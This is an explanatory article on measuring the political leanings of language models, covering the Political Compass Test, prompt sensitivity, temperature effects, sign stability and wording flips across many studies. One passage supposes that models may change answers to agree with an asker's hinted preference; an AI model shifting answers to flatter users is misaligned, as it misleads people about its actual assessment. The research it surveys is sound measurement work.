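# How stable the measured political leanings of language models are when uncertainty is reported

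## The finding that chatbots lean left and libertarian, and how it was obtained

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are language models with extra training that makes them answer people. Since late 2022, researchers have been giving chatbots political questionnaires, like those people fill in online or answer for pollsters, and scoring the answers as they would a person's. Most of the scores are left of centre on economic questions and libertarian on social ones.

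In this research, "left" and "libertarian" are positions on a particular questionnaire, not judgements about which politics a chatbot ought to have. A model can come out left on one questionnaire and centrist on another. The finding is usually reported as a single point on a chart, and how much can be concluded from that point depends on several small decisions made in producing it.

### Putting a questionnaire to a model

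The researcher first writes a prompt, the text that the model receives. A typical prompt has an opening question ("What is your opinion on the following proposition?"), one statement from the questionnaire, the list of permitted answers and, very often, an instruction to pick one of them. That instruction makes the question a forced choice, which doesn't allow a neutral answer or a refusal.

A language model outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, rather than a single answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with added context that casts it as a Democrat, is asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The letters A to D get log probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8, which is about 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a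 fair amount" and almost nothing for the other two.

A researcher can stop there and use the percentages. The alternative is to let the model write its answer. Software then draws the next word at random, after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. If z_i is the model's raw score for option i and T is the temperature, the chance of drawing that option is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

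In the gun example a temperature of 1 leaves the split at 55 to 45, a temperature of 0.7 stretches it to 57 to 43, and as T approaches zero "a great deal" wins practically every time. So a model can give a firm-looking answer at low temperature where the underlying probabilities were close to a coin toss. (Some variation survives even at a setting of zero, as Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, point out.)

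The researcher then has to match each written reply to one of the permitted options. Word-matching works if the reply is just "Agree". For longer replies, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) used a second model, GPT-3.5, to assign each one to an option. GPT-3.5's choices matched Rozado's own in 93% of a sample of 119 chatbot replies. When a reply fitted no option, Rozado asked again, up to ten times.

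The rest of the conversation also matters. Rozado cleared the history before every item. Motoki and colleagues gave the model the statements as a list, so its earlier answers were in the context when it answered the later ones.

### The Political Compass Test

Studies in this literature often use the Political Compass Test (PCT), a public website that dates from 2001. It has 62 statements. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, count seven on the respondent's country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, five on religion and six on sex. Some are recognisably political ("The freer the market, the freer the people"), while others are less obviously so, such as the statement that astrology accurately explains many things. The respondent chooses between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly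 agree", with no neutral option.

The website turns the answers into two coordinates, each a weighted sum. The economic coordinate runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and the social one from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). The weights are proprietary, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting coordinates. The typical error on the 50 sets held out for checking was about 0.003 points, which leaves little doubt about how the scoring works.

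| Axis | Statements with weight | Average movement between extreme options | Range across statements | Standard deviation under random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 18 | 1.11 points | 0.75 to 1.38 | 1.98 |
| Social | 43 | 0.47 points | 0.36 to 0.57 | 1.24 |

No statement counts towards both axes, and the one about restricting the power of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies counts towards neither. An earlier reconstruction, which Debevc and colleagues cite, had 17 economic and 45 social statements. The topic headings don't reliably show which axis a statement counts towards. Without the unscored statement, the economy heading has at most 13 statements that count towards the economic axis, so at least five of the 18 economic statements must come from other headings.

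The 18 economic statements, at 1.11 points each, and the 43 social statements, at 0.47 points each, both add up to about 20 points, the full length of an axis. The economic score therefore depends on fewer statements, each with a larger effect. A model that switches from one extreme to the other on three economic statements can move more than three points on that axis, while the same change on three social statements moves it about one and a half points on the social axis.

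Nothing in the test places the average citizen at (0, 0). Debevc and colleagues see no reason to expect the public of any given country to average out at that point, since what counts as mainstream differs between societies. The statements are also a quarter of a century old, and some that once divided the parties may no longer do so. A score of −4 is therefore four points left of the test's own zero and doesn't show where a chatbot stands relative to voters.

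*Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) had ChatGPT place itself on a left–right scale and then answer 16 questions on political economy. The study compared ChatGPT's answers with those of people in the European Social Survey and found that they were further left than ChatGPT's own placement. The PCT alone cannot show this gap because it includes no data on voters.

A score near zero is also ambiguous because random guessing can produce one. Rozado tested five base models, which have been through the first stage of training but not the later stages that make a chatbot. Their scores were close to the centre and mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers. He notes that even a coherent respondent can score near the centre in two ways, by being moderate about most things or by holding strong positions on both sides that cancel out. Grok's answers to political conversations in *The Political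 Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) are an example of cancelling, since they leaned conservative on security and national strength and liberal on social justice, with a moderate net result.

### The studies behind the headline

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte published the first PCT paper, *The political ideology of conversational AI*, in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. They tested ChatGPT on the PCT and on two voting advice applications, the German Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer, which match a voter's answers on policy questions to the parties' positions. ChatGPT's answers were left-libertarian on the PCT and closest to the Greens in both countries. In Germany, its alignment score was 72.4% with the Greens, 55.3% with the Conservatives and 38.2% with the Nationalists.

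That paper used 130 different political statements. It put the 38 German and 62 PCT statements to ChatGPT six times each, counting robustness checks, and the 30 Dutch ones once, which gives the "630 political statements" in its abstract. It also reports that ChatGPT favoured the German Socialists by 13.7 percentage points more than the electorate did. Most of that gap comes from the method, which converts alignment scores into vote shares by dividing each by the total. A model that agreed equally with all six parties would have given the Socialists a sixth of its "vote", some 11 points above their actual share. The ordering of the parties is more reliable than the size of this gap.

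Motoki and colleagues did more to account for randomness. They ran the PCT 100 times with the statements in shuffled order, and collected three sets of answers: the model's default, its imitation of an average Democrat and its imitation of an average Republican. Across the 62 statements, the default answers correlated 0.96 with the imitation Democrat's and −0.12 with the imitation Republican's. They also correlated 0.97 with those of an imitation Lula supporter in Brazil and 0.98 with those of an imitation Labour supporter in Britain. When the team plotted the individual runs on the compass, some fell on opposite sides of an axis.

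Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sharply criticized this study the month it was published, in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023). They objected that it compared the model's answers with the model's own imitation of a Democrat, not with a survey of Democrats. They also objected that it tested text-davinci-003, which was not the model behind ChatGPT at the time, though they grant in a footnote that the study included a version from ChatGPT's first months. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, identifies the model only as "version 3.5", which could refer to several models.

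The post also reports a check by Colin Fraser that is more damaging, if it holds up. When he reversed the order in which the prompt asked for the Democrat's and the Republican's answers, the default answers agreed with the Republican most of the time. If the correlation of 0.96 depends on that order, it is weak evidence of a political lean, however many times the researchers repeat the run.

Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's surveys of Americans instead of a political compass test. They read the answer probabilities of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and measured how far each model's distribution was from the answers of 60 demographic groups. Models trained with human feedback, in which people's judgements of the outputs are used to adjust the model, had moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One of them,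 text-davinci-003, put more than 99% of its probability on approval of Joe Biden, but gave conservative answers on religion. This is probably the best of the early designs because it compares models with real people, though the people are all American and the questions are all in English.

Rozado's study is the broadest. Between December 2023 and January 2024, he gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7 where he could set it. The models' average PCT position was −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. Most of the other tests also put the models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrist, and Rozado leaves the reason open.

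Rozado's confidence interval for the average economic score, −4.39 to −3.00, describes the mean of 24 models and does not show how much any one model's score would change under different questioning. He does report that scores varied little between retakes, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) of 8%, even though he wrapped the statements in randomly chosen phrases. But he drew a new pair of phrases for every statement, so the effects of particular wordings probably averaged out within each run. They would not average out this way if a researcher used one wording for all 62 statements.

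Newer models have produced the same finding. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested a set that includes GPT-5 and Grok 4, with ten runs per model, and reports that 96.3% of the models fall in the libertarian-left quadrant. However, it also reports that the social axis follows cultural progressivism more closely than attitudes to authority. The paper's text counts 26 models and its chart shows 33, so the percentage is best read as "nearly all".

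### What the early papers had in common

Röttger and colleagues searched for every paper that had given the PCT to a language model by February 12, 2024, and found 12. Ten of them used prompts designed to force one of the four answers. The forcing mattered because GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of the 62 statements when Narayanan and Kapoor asked it directly. The other two papers let the models write freely and used a classifier to sort the text into agreement and disagreement.

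All 12 papers tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only five also tested other models. Two of the papers took their PCT result from a third, so the 12 results are not all separate measurements. Eight papers did not report generation settings such as temperature. Röttger and colleagues think it very likely that six of those eight asked each question only once, at a setting where asking again could have produced a different answer.

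Only three of the papers tested robustness other than by repeating the same prompt. Hartmann and colleagues tried five variants, once each. ChatGPT stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout, but it looked considerably more centrist when they negated the statements. Motoki and colleagues shuffled the order, and Feng and colleagues tried six paraphrases of the statements and six of the prompt. On a looser count, Rozado's use of random phrases would make a fourth paper. The reviewers judged that none of these tests established that the results were robust to the prompt.

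The coordinates in the review support them. In these papers, GPT-3.5 alone, a name that covers several versions, has approximate economic scores from −7 to 0 and social scores from −6 to −4. These ranges exclude one study in Bangla, which placed it on the authoritarian right, with an economic score of +2 and a social score of +3.

A single point on the chart does not show how much a model's score would vary if the researcher changed the wording, the answer format, the language or the questionnaire, or whether the score would ever cross zero. Crossing zero matters more than the size of the variation, because "leans left" is a claim about the side of the scale, and a score that varies between −7 and −2 is consistent with it.

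It is also unclear whether models can be ranked from left to right. The scores of Rozado's 24 models had a standard deviation of 1.74 on the economic axis, and Röttger and colleagues shifted GPT-3.5's score by 1.7 just by rephrasing the opening question. Two models that score one point apart in one test could easily swap order in another.

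## From a single score to a distribution of scores

Researchers can test how much a coordinate depends on how questions are asked by asking them in many ways and keeping every result. Wording also affects tests of models' other abilities. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) scored 16 models on paraphrases of the same task instructions. For the vast majority of tasks, the top three models under the original instruction were not the top three by average score across the paraphrases. In political measurement, *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) built 30 prompt variations into a measure based on the World Values Survey and applied it to eleven models. The models with chatbot-style training still leaned left, but how far depended on the prompt. Debevc and colleagues varied much more than the wording, and their method is worth following step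 by step.

### Drawing 300 ways of asking

The study tested eight models that anyone can download and run: Google's Gemma 3 in four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 in four sizes, from 4 to 32 billion. Each model ran at three levels of numerical precision, because users often compress a model to save memory.

A prompt configuration is one complete way of putting a statement to the model. When the model is not given a political role, the choices are 14 languages, six introductions (counting no introduction as one), five instructions, two layouts, four styles of answer label and four arrangements of the options, which makes 13,440 configurations. Running all 62 PCT statements through each would take more than 830,000 evaluations per model at a single level of precision.

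Debevc and colleagues instead drew 300 configurations by Latin hypercube sampling. This method cuts the range of each factor into as many equal slices as there are draws, uses every slice once, and pairs the slices of different factors at random. With two factors, it is like placing rooks on a chessboard so that every row and column holds exactly one. In a set of 300, each language comes up about 21 times, each instruction about 60 times and each label style about 75 times, whereas a plain random draw might include 12 prompts in one language and 32 in another. The design measures the average effect of a factor such as label style well, but it is poor at detecting an instruction that fails only in Persian, because it does not balance every combination of factors.

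For each statement in each configuration, the software runs the model once and reads the probabilities of the four answer labels at a temperature of 1. The model doesn't write anything. The expected score is then

E[C | s] = Σ_q Σ_i p_i(q, s) · w_i(q),

where C is the coordinate, s the configuration, q a statement, p_i the probability of answer i and w_i the points which that answer carries. The mean of the 300 expected scores is the design-averaged estimate. One weakness is that the software rescales the four probabilities to add up to 100%, whatever else the model might have preferred to write. A model that would have refused to answer still gets a coordinate.

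### Splitting the variance in two

The law of total variance divides the spread of the coordinate into two parts:

Var[C] = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s]).

Debevc and colleagues call E[Var(C | s)] response entropy. It is the variance due to the model's spread of probability over the answers to a fixed prompt, averaged over configurations. It is measured in squared compass points and is not the entropy of information theory. Var(E[C | s]) is prompt sensitivity, the variance of the expected coordinate across configurations.

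In an invented example, two equally likely wordings give expected economic scores of −3 and −5, each with a response variance of 1. The mean is −4 and the response entropy is 1. Each expected score is one point from the mean, so prompt sensitivity is also 1. The total variance is therefore 2, and the standard deviation is √2 (about 1.41).

Suppose a researcher repeatedly picks one of the two wordings at random and records a full set of answers each time. The standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of draws, falls from 0.45 after 10 draws to 0.14 after 100 and 0.08 after 300. The standard deviation stays at about 1.41 because extra draws do not change the difference between the two wordings' scores.

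Both numbers are worth reporting. A reader who sees only "−4, plus or minus 0.16" could easily conclude that any careful test would land near −4, when in this example a single set of answers would miss by more than a point about half the time. A reader who sees only the 1.41 can't tell whether the average comes from ten draws or 300. (Debevc and colleagues do slightly better than this example, since they calculate expected scores directly from the probabilities. Response entropy then adds nothing to the error of their mean.)

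They split prompt sensitivity further into a share for each factor and a remainder that no single factor explains, and give each share as a standard deviation in compass points. With 5,400 configurations per model, including those with political roles, almost any real effect is statistically significant, so its size is more informative than its p-value. They found more response entropy on the economic axis than on the social axis, as one would expect from the economic axis's heavier weights, but less unexplained prompt sensitivity. The totals for the two axes were similar.

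### Why temperature zero looks steadier than it is

Many studies use greedy decoding, which sets the temperature to zero so that the model always gives its most probable answer. Debevc and colleagues recalculated the results for their four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2. At lower temperatures, response entropy fell but prompt sensitivity rose, and their total stayed roughly the same.

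A hypothetical example shows how this happens. A model must choose between two answers whose scores differ by one point, and it gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 55% under one wording and 45% under another. At a temperature of 1, the response variance is 0.2475 and the variance between wordings is 0.0025. Under greedy decoding, the model always gives the higher-scoring answer to the first wording and the lower-scoring answer to the second, so the response variance falls to zero and the variance between wordings rises to 0.25, leaving the total unchanged at 0.25.

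A researcher who repeats one prompt at temperature zero gets nearly the same score each time and may report almost no error, although a trivial rewording would have changed the score. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) used a temperature of 0.5 because, they argue, counting deterministic repeats as independent observations overstates the sample size.

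The effect was much stronger in Qwen than in Gemma, whose curves were fairly flat. Debevc and colleagues settled on a temperature of 1. They say this maximizes the political signal, meaning the separation between the roles they asked models to play, but they also report that the signal falls steadily as temperature rises, so 1 is better seen as a compromise that avoids inflating prompt sensitivity.

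In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models through ten prompts, with two values each for temperature and two other generation settings. Temperature had no significant effect on any model's scores, while the prompt strongly affected the economic scores and, less consistently, the social ones. This result and that of Debevc and colleagues can both be true despite their apparent disagreement, because Kamal and colleagues tested whether temperature moves the average score, while Debevc and colleagues asked how the variance around that average divides up. Kamal and colleagues also tested each setting on its own, so the variation between prompts remained in the background noise and could have hidden a small effect of temperature.

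### Four quantities that papers call uncertainty

An error bar on a political score can stand for any of several things, and papers don't always make clear which.

| Quantity | What the researcher changes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Nothing: the same prompt goes in again | Wording, language, format, choice of items |
| Prompt sensitivity | Wording, language, answer format or option order | Choice of items |
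| Item-resampling interval | Which of the existing items count, and how often | Other prompts, and questions that the instrument never asks |
| Difference between instruments | The whole questionnaire or task | The variation within each instrument |

Run-to-run variation is the easiest kind to measure and usually the smallest. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) advises treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty. He reanalysed a leaderboard of AI agents on which the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he added the variation from the choice of tasks and from the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

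To get an item-resampling interval, Levy Yeyati and colleagues drew 18 statements at random, with replacement, from the PCT's 18 economic statements, so some counted more than once and others not at all. They recalculated the result, repeated this 10,000 times and kept the middle 95%. In one comparison, Mistral Large scored 1.31 points further left in French than in English. This difference looks solid when measured across four runs, where its standard deviation was only 0.32. But the item-resampling interval ran from −3.19 to +0.94, so the direction of the shift depends on which statements the questionnaire includes.

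The PCT is a fixed list, not a random sample of all possible political statements, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues don't treat these intervals as ordinary sampling error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the usual reason for resampling the items anyway. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the second is not reliably better, even if both would give exactly the same answers tomorrow, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. This matters to anyone who cares about more than those 100 questions. It applies to the PCT because people who say that a chatbot leans left generally mean something broader than its answers to 62 statements from 2001.

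Wang uses the same law of total variance as Debevc and colleagues, but with questions in place of prompt configurations. He credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with bringing that version to language models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) separates the variance into three terms, for items, prompts and runs. The statement "we decomposed the variance" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what varied.

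Resampling within one questionnaire cannot reveal differences between instruments. In Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss questionnaire and most with centrist parties on real referendums. An error bar calculated from the questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference.

Extra data reduces only the kind of variance that it samples. Messing has a formula for this. Without its terms for temperature, judging models and leftover error, it reads

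Var(mean) = σ²_item / N + σ²_prompt / V + σ²_item×prompt / (N·V) + σ²_run / (N·V·R)

for N items, V prompts and R runs of each. The σ²_item×prompt term covers prompts that affect some items more than others. In a study with one prompt, V is 1 and the whole of σ²_prompt remains, however many times the researcher repeats the test. More data can even make matters worse. In Messing's simulations with comparisons of chatbot answers, conventional 95% intervals from a single configuration did reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 they contained the right value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average of that one configuration.

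### Who decides which prompts count

The main objection to reporting a distribution of scores is that the distribution depends on the researcher's list of prompts. There is no official population of ways to ask a chatbot about politics, so the researcher has to decide which variants are equivalent and how much weight to give each one.

Debevc and colleagues give all 14 languages equal weight, so English and Slovenian each make up about 7% of their average, which doesn't match any actual group of users. In one introduction, they tell the model to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter". In their English tests with written answers, this introduction moved the social score towards the authoritarian end in all 12 model variants, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points. One could reasonably call it a different question, not a rewording. They also describe the weights of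 the introductions in two incompatible ways. In one place the blank introduction gets half of the draws, and in another each of the six introductions gets about 50 of the 300.

A single prompt variant or language can greatly change the share of variance attributed to prompts or languages. Messing gave models multiple-choice exam questions with four prompt variants, and the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth variant had no instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many of the replies. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a similar effect in how chatbots describe brands in eight languages. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance with English included and 5.1% without it.

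The shares of variance also depend on the outcome measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, attributed 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt, but only 4% of the variance in fluency. This is a reason for caution about a result from Sakhawat and colleagues, cited by Barmettler, that the choice of model explains over 90% of the variance in political scores and phrasing under 2%. Phrasing's share can also shrink simply because the researcher adds more varied models. A standard deviation in compass points doesn't have this problem.

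One reply to the objection is to decide which variants count as equivalent before looking at the results. Messing requires that variants keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. That rule would probably exclude the "safety filter" introduction. It may also exclude translations, since they alter the content, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues recommend a separate score for each language. Researchers can still vary features that fail the test, but Messing would report their effects beside the estimate instead of averaging over them.

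Another reply is that using a single prompt is also a choice of population, with all the weight on one wording. With a sample of configurations, readers who dislike the weights can apply their own, although they may lose precision: someone interested only in English has about 21 of each 300 configurations left. Computing time is no longer much of a reason to use one prompt. The main PCT experiment of Debevc and colleagues took about 40 hours of processor time on data-centre chips. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) describes a method that estimates the distribution of scores over 100 prompt templates, on one standard benchmark, with as much computation as two ordinary evaluations.

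Statisticians have a similar dispute about multiverse analysis, in which a researcher repeats an analysis under every reasonable set of choices. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes between treating the spread of results as an estimate in its own right and using it to learn which choices matter, and reports that scholars tend to favour the second. That seems the right way to read the 300 configurations too, because they are good evidence about which features of a prompt change the score but much weaker evidence about what a typical user would see.

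### Whether the score changes side

The weights matter less for which side of zero a model is on. Sign stability is the share of prompt configurations in which a coordinate stays on the same side of zero. If it is 100%, the average has the same sign whatever the weights, because an average of negative numbers is always negative. If 300 randomly drawn configurations all fall on the left, very probably less than 1% of the full population of configurations falls on the right.

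The spread of the scores alone doesn't determine sign stability. In the invented example with expected scores of −3 and −5, sign stability is 100%. If both scores move 3.5 points to the right, to +0.5 and −1.5, the total variance is still 2, but sign stability drops to 50%.

Debevc and colleagues don't report this share. The closest figure they give is the percentage of statements whose most probable answer is on the left or libertarian side, where chance is 50%. For the largest Gemma model without a political role, this is 71% on the economic axis, or about 13 of the 18 statements. About four of those would have to switch sides, with none switching the other way, to make the two sides even. The smallest Gemma model is at exactly 50%, so it has no lean whose stability one could measure.

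This also explains how a model's overall lean can stay stable even when its individual answers change. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes switched between voting for and against a motion when the prompt changed, but the broad ideological pattern was the same under every paraphrase.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues come closest to a direct count. They placed five models on the PCT in three languages, and all 15 placements were left of zero on the economic axis. On the social axis, 14 were libertarian, and the exception was GPT-3.5 in French, at +0.31. Three languages per model is a very small sample of the ways to ask the questions, but the results agree with the statement counts that, among models that respond to the content of the questions, the side of the scale a model falls on is much more stable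 than its distance from zero.

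## Changing the wording of the question

A researcher can reword a political question without changing the statement it asks about, for example by replacing "What is your opinion on the following proposition?" with "What is your view on the following proposition?" The researcher can also rewrite the statement itself, for example by putting it into the passive, or negate it. Negation reverses the meaning, so a model that responds to the content should switch from agreeing to disagreeing. This makes negation a more demanding test than paraphrasing, because a model that agrees with everything looks consistent until someone negates the statements.

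In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues reword yes-or-no questions in ways that include adding phrases that seek agreement. These are borderline cases of rewording, because such a phrase keeps the question's content but hints at the answer the asker would like. A changed answer could therefore be a sign of flattery more than of sensitivity to wording.

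### Ten lead-ins, two models

Röttger and colleagues wrote ten lead-ins that differ by a few words and used each one to put all 62 PCT statements to two models, at a temperature of zero. Every prompt ended with a forced-choice instruction which said that the asker would lose their job if the model didn't pick an option. That is a strange way to ask for an opinion, but it produced usable answers 100% of the time from Mistral 7B, a small open model, and 98.4% of the time from GPT-3.5. These were the two lead-ins that placed each model furthest apart:

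| Model | Lead-in | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Asks how it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks how it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

The straight-line distance is about 2.9 points for Mistral and 3.0 for GPT-3.5. Röttger and colleagues point out that this is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT website in 2020. That comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because the website put the two candidates less than three points apart on axes that are 20 points long. The paper also reports that GPT-3.5 became 117% more left-leaning and Mistral 66%. Mistral's economic score actually moved further, by 2.4 points against 1.7, but GPT-3.5's percentage is larger because it started closer to zero.

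The "perceives" lead-in gave the more left-wing of the two results for Mistral but the less left-wing one for GPT-3.5. A researcher therefore can't correct for a lead-in by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

All 20 results were in the left-libertarian quadrant, so changing the lead-in moved the scores a long way but never out of that quadrant. A "spinning arrow", as in the paper's title, would have pointed right some of the time. After a similar check, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) described its models' opinions as "moderately stable", which would be a fair description of these coordinates too. But only ten lead-ins were tested. Even if they were a random sample, ten out of ten on the left would be compatible with about a quarter of all possible lead-ins giving results on the right.

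### Wording, generation settings and further training

Kamal and colleagues used the same ten lead-ins in their study of generation settings. The lead-in had a less consistent effect on the social axis, where it was statistically significant for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3, Mistral or Falcon 3. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further on new text) and repeated the tests on the fine-tuned copies. With 2,693 completed tests in all, the lead-in had a significant effect on both axes in every model. The earlier tests may therefore have been too few to detect some of the effects on the social axis. On another questionnaire, 8 Values, the lead-in had a significant effect in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and scale.

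The number of beams, or candidate answers the software keeps while the model writes, was the only generation setting that affected the scores. It affected both of Falcon's scores and Llama 3's social score, although the paper's main text names only Falcon.

Fine-tuning could shift the score further than any of these. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned on eight datasets, four political and four neutral, and the neutral ones changed the scores about as often as the political ones. Training Mistral on summaries of scientific papers changed its economic score by 4.28 points, compared with 2.36 for summaries of political news.

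They conclude that the PCT may not be a valid measure of a model's bias, arguing that people don't change their answers when someone rephrases the question or shows them mathematical formulae. This is hard to dispute for formulae but too strong for rephrasing, because survey researchers have known since the 1970s that wording somewhat affects people's answers. Röttger and colleagues cite that work and claim, more cautiously, that models are much less stable than people.

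### Flips on single statements

Answers to individual statements varied a good deal more than the coordinates suggest. In the ten-lead-in experiment, changing the lead-in switched Mistral's answer between agreement and disagreement on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5's on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

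Flips like this also occur with wordings other than those ten lead-ins. Haller, Vamvas and Jäger (2024), in *Yes, no, maybe?*, tested 500 paraphrases of each PCT statement and found that even the models with high overall stability flipped on some of them. Within the same model, answers to some statements were much more stable than answers to others. The parliamentary-motion study found the same pattern, with votes flipping while the overall position stayed steady.

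Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, on 24 issues, mostly disputes in Asia, the Middle East and eastern Europe. They asked each question in three versions and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then tried to change that stance by presenting an opposing argument, presenting arguments from both sides, reversing the question and, where applicable, asking in the local languages. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of these changed the stance.

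That figure understates how stable the stances are under rewording, because a counterargument adds new information. On the direct questions alone, models gave conflicting answers across the three versions in 42 of the 216 cases, or 19%. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each did so on one issue, and Mistral 7B did so on 11. Reversing the question changed the majority stance in 27 cases, though some of the reversals aren't true opposites. For example, a model can say without contradiction that Palestinians are entitled to their land and that Israelis are entitled to theirs.

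The most controlled study of phrasing, *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, July 2026), rewrote each of 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in up to six ways. Four rewrites changed only the grammar and kept the meaning. The other two reversed the meaning, one with "not" and the other with an opposite, such as "unable" for "able". Two sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 rated every version 30 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

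Huang and colleagues split the variance of the ratings into parts due to the policy, the phrasing and chance variation between repeats. Taking the three parts as the total, phrasing had these shares:

| Rewrite that keeps the meaning | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make a request for" instead of "request" | 7% | 8% | 13% | 7% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 21% | 12% | 18% | 12% |
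| "What they should request is…" | 24% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| "It is the certificate that…" | 24% | 24% | 29% | 25% |

The policy accounted for 61% to 91% of the variation in ratings, and chance for 10% at most. For the larger Gemma model, ratings of two phrasings of the same policy typically differed by 0.5 to 0.9 points on the seven-point scale, while ratings of different policies differed by about 1.7. So the models mostly responded to what the statement proposed, though a change of grammar could still move a rating by half a point or more. A more divisive set of statements would make phrasing's share look smaller.

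Huang and colleagues also counted flips, where a model took different sides on two statements with the same meaning, or the same side on two statements with opposite meanings. Rewrites that reversed a statement's meaning caused the most flips. The highest flip rate for any rewrite was 27% in the smaller Gemma and 19% in the larger, and 23% in the smaller Qwen and 14% in the larger. The larger models' lower rates are partly due to the counting rule, which leaves out any pair where either answer is close to neutral. The larger Gemma gave a clear answer only slightly more than half of the time.

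The researchers ran a rewritten statement through the model and swapped in internal activations from the original to find where the shift in the answer arises. Swaps in the middle and late layers did the most to restore the original answer, broadly across all the rewrites tested. Different changes of grammar therefore seem to affect the answer through much the same late stage of processing, although the experiment doesn't show where the sensitivity begins.

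### Why many flips can leave the total almost unchanged

A questionnaire score is a sum, and flips in opposite directions cancel. If the four answers to a PCT statement are evenly spaced, going from "disagree" to "agree" on an average economic statement moves the score by 0.37 points, a third of the 1.11 points that Debevc and colleagues found between the extremes. When r statements flip to the right and l to the left, the score changes by

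ΔC = 0.37 × (r − l).

Suppose a model scores −4 and a rewording flips six of the 18 economic statements:

| Flips to the right | Flips to the left | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.7 | −3.3 |
| 6 | 0 | +2.2 | −1.8 |

Although a third of the answers have changed sides, the model's score is still left of zero even in the worst case. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the typical change in the score is 0.37 × √6, or about 0.9 points.

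The total score can also move without any answers flipping sides. If seven left-wing answers go from "agree" to "strongly agree", the score moves 2.6 points to the left. Changes like these may explain part of Mistral's 2.4-point shift. The number of flips and the size of the shift are therefore poor guides to each other.

Changes in individual answers cancel out only if they go in both directions. Haller and colleagues found that models tend to agree more with statements with a positive tone, and this preference could push many answers in the same direction. Negating the statements can separate the preference from the political content. As a simple model, let c be the part of a score that comes from content and a the part that comes from a habit of agreeing. The original questionnaire gives c + a, and the negated one, scored in reverse, gives c − a. If a model scores −6 on the first and −2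 on the second, then c is −4 and a is −2, so a third of the original lean came from the habit. Hartmann and colleagues' result with a negated PCT fits this pattern, since ChatGPT looked more centrist but stayed in the same quadrant.

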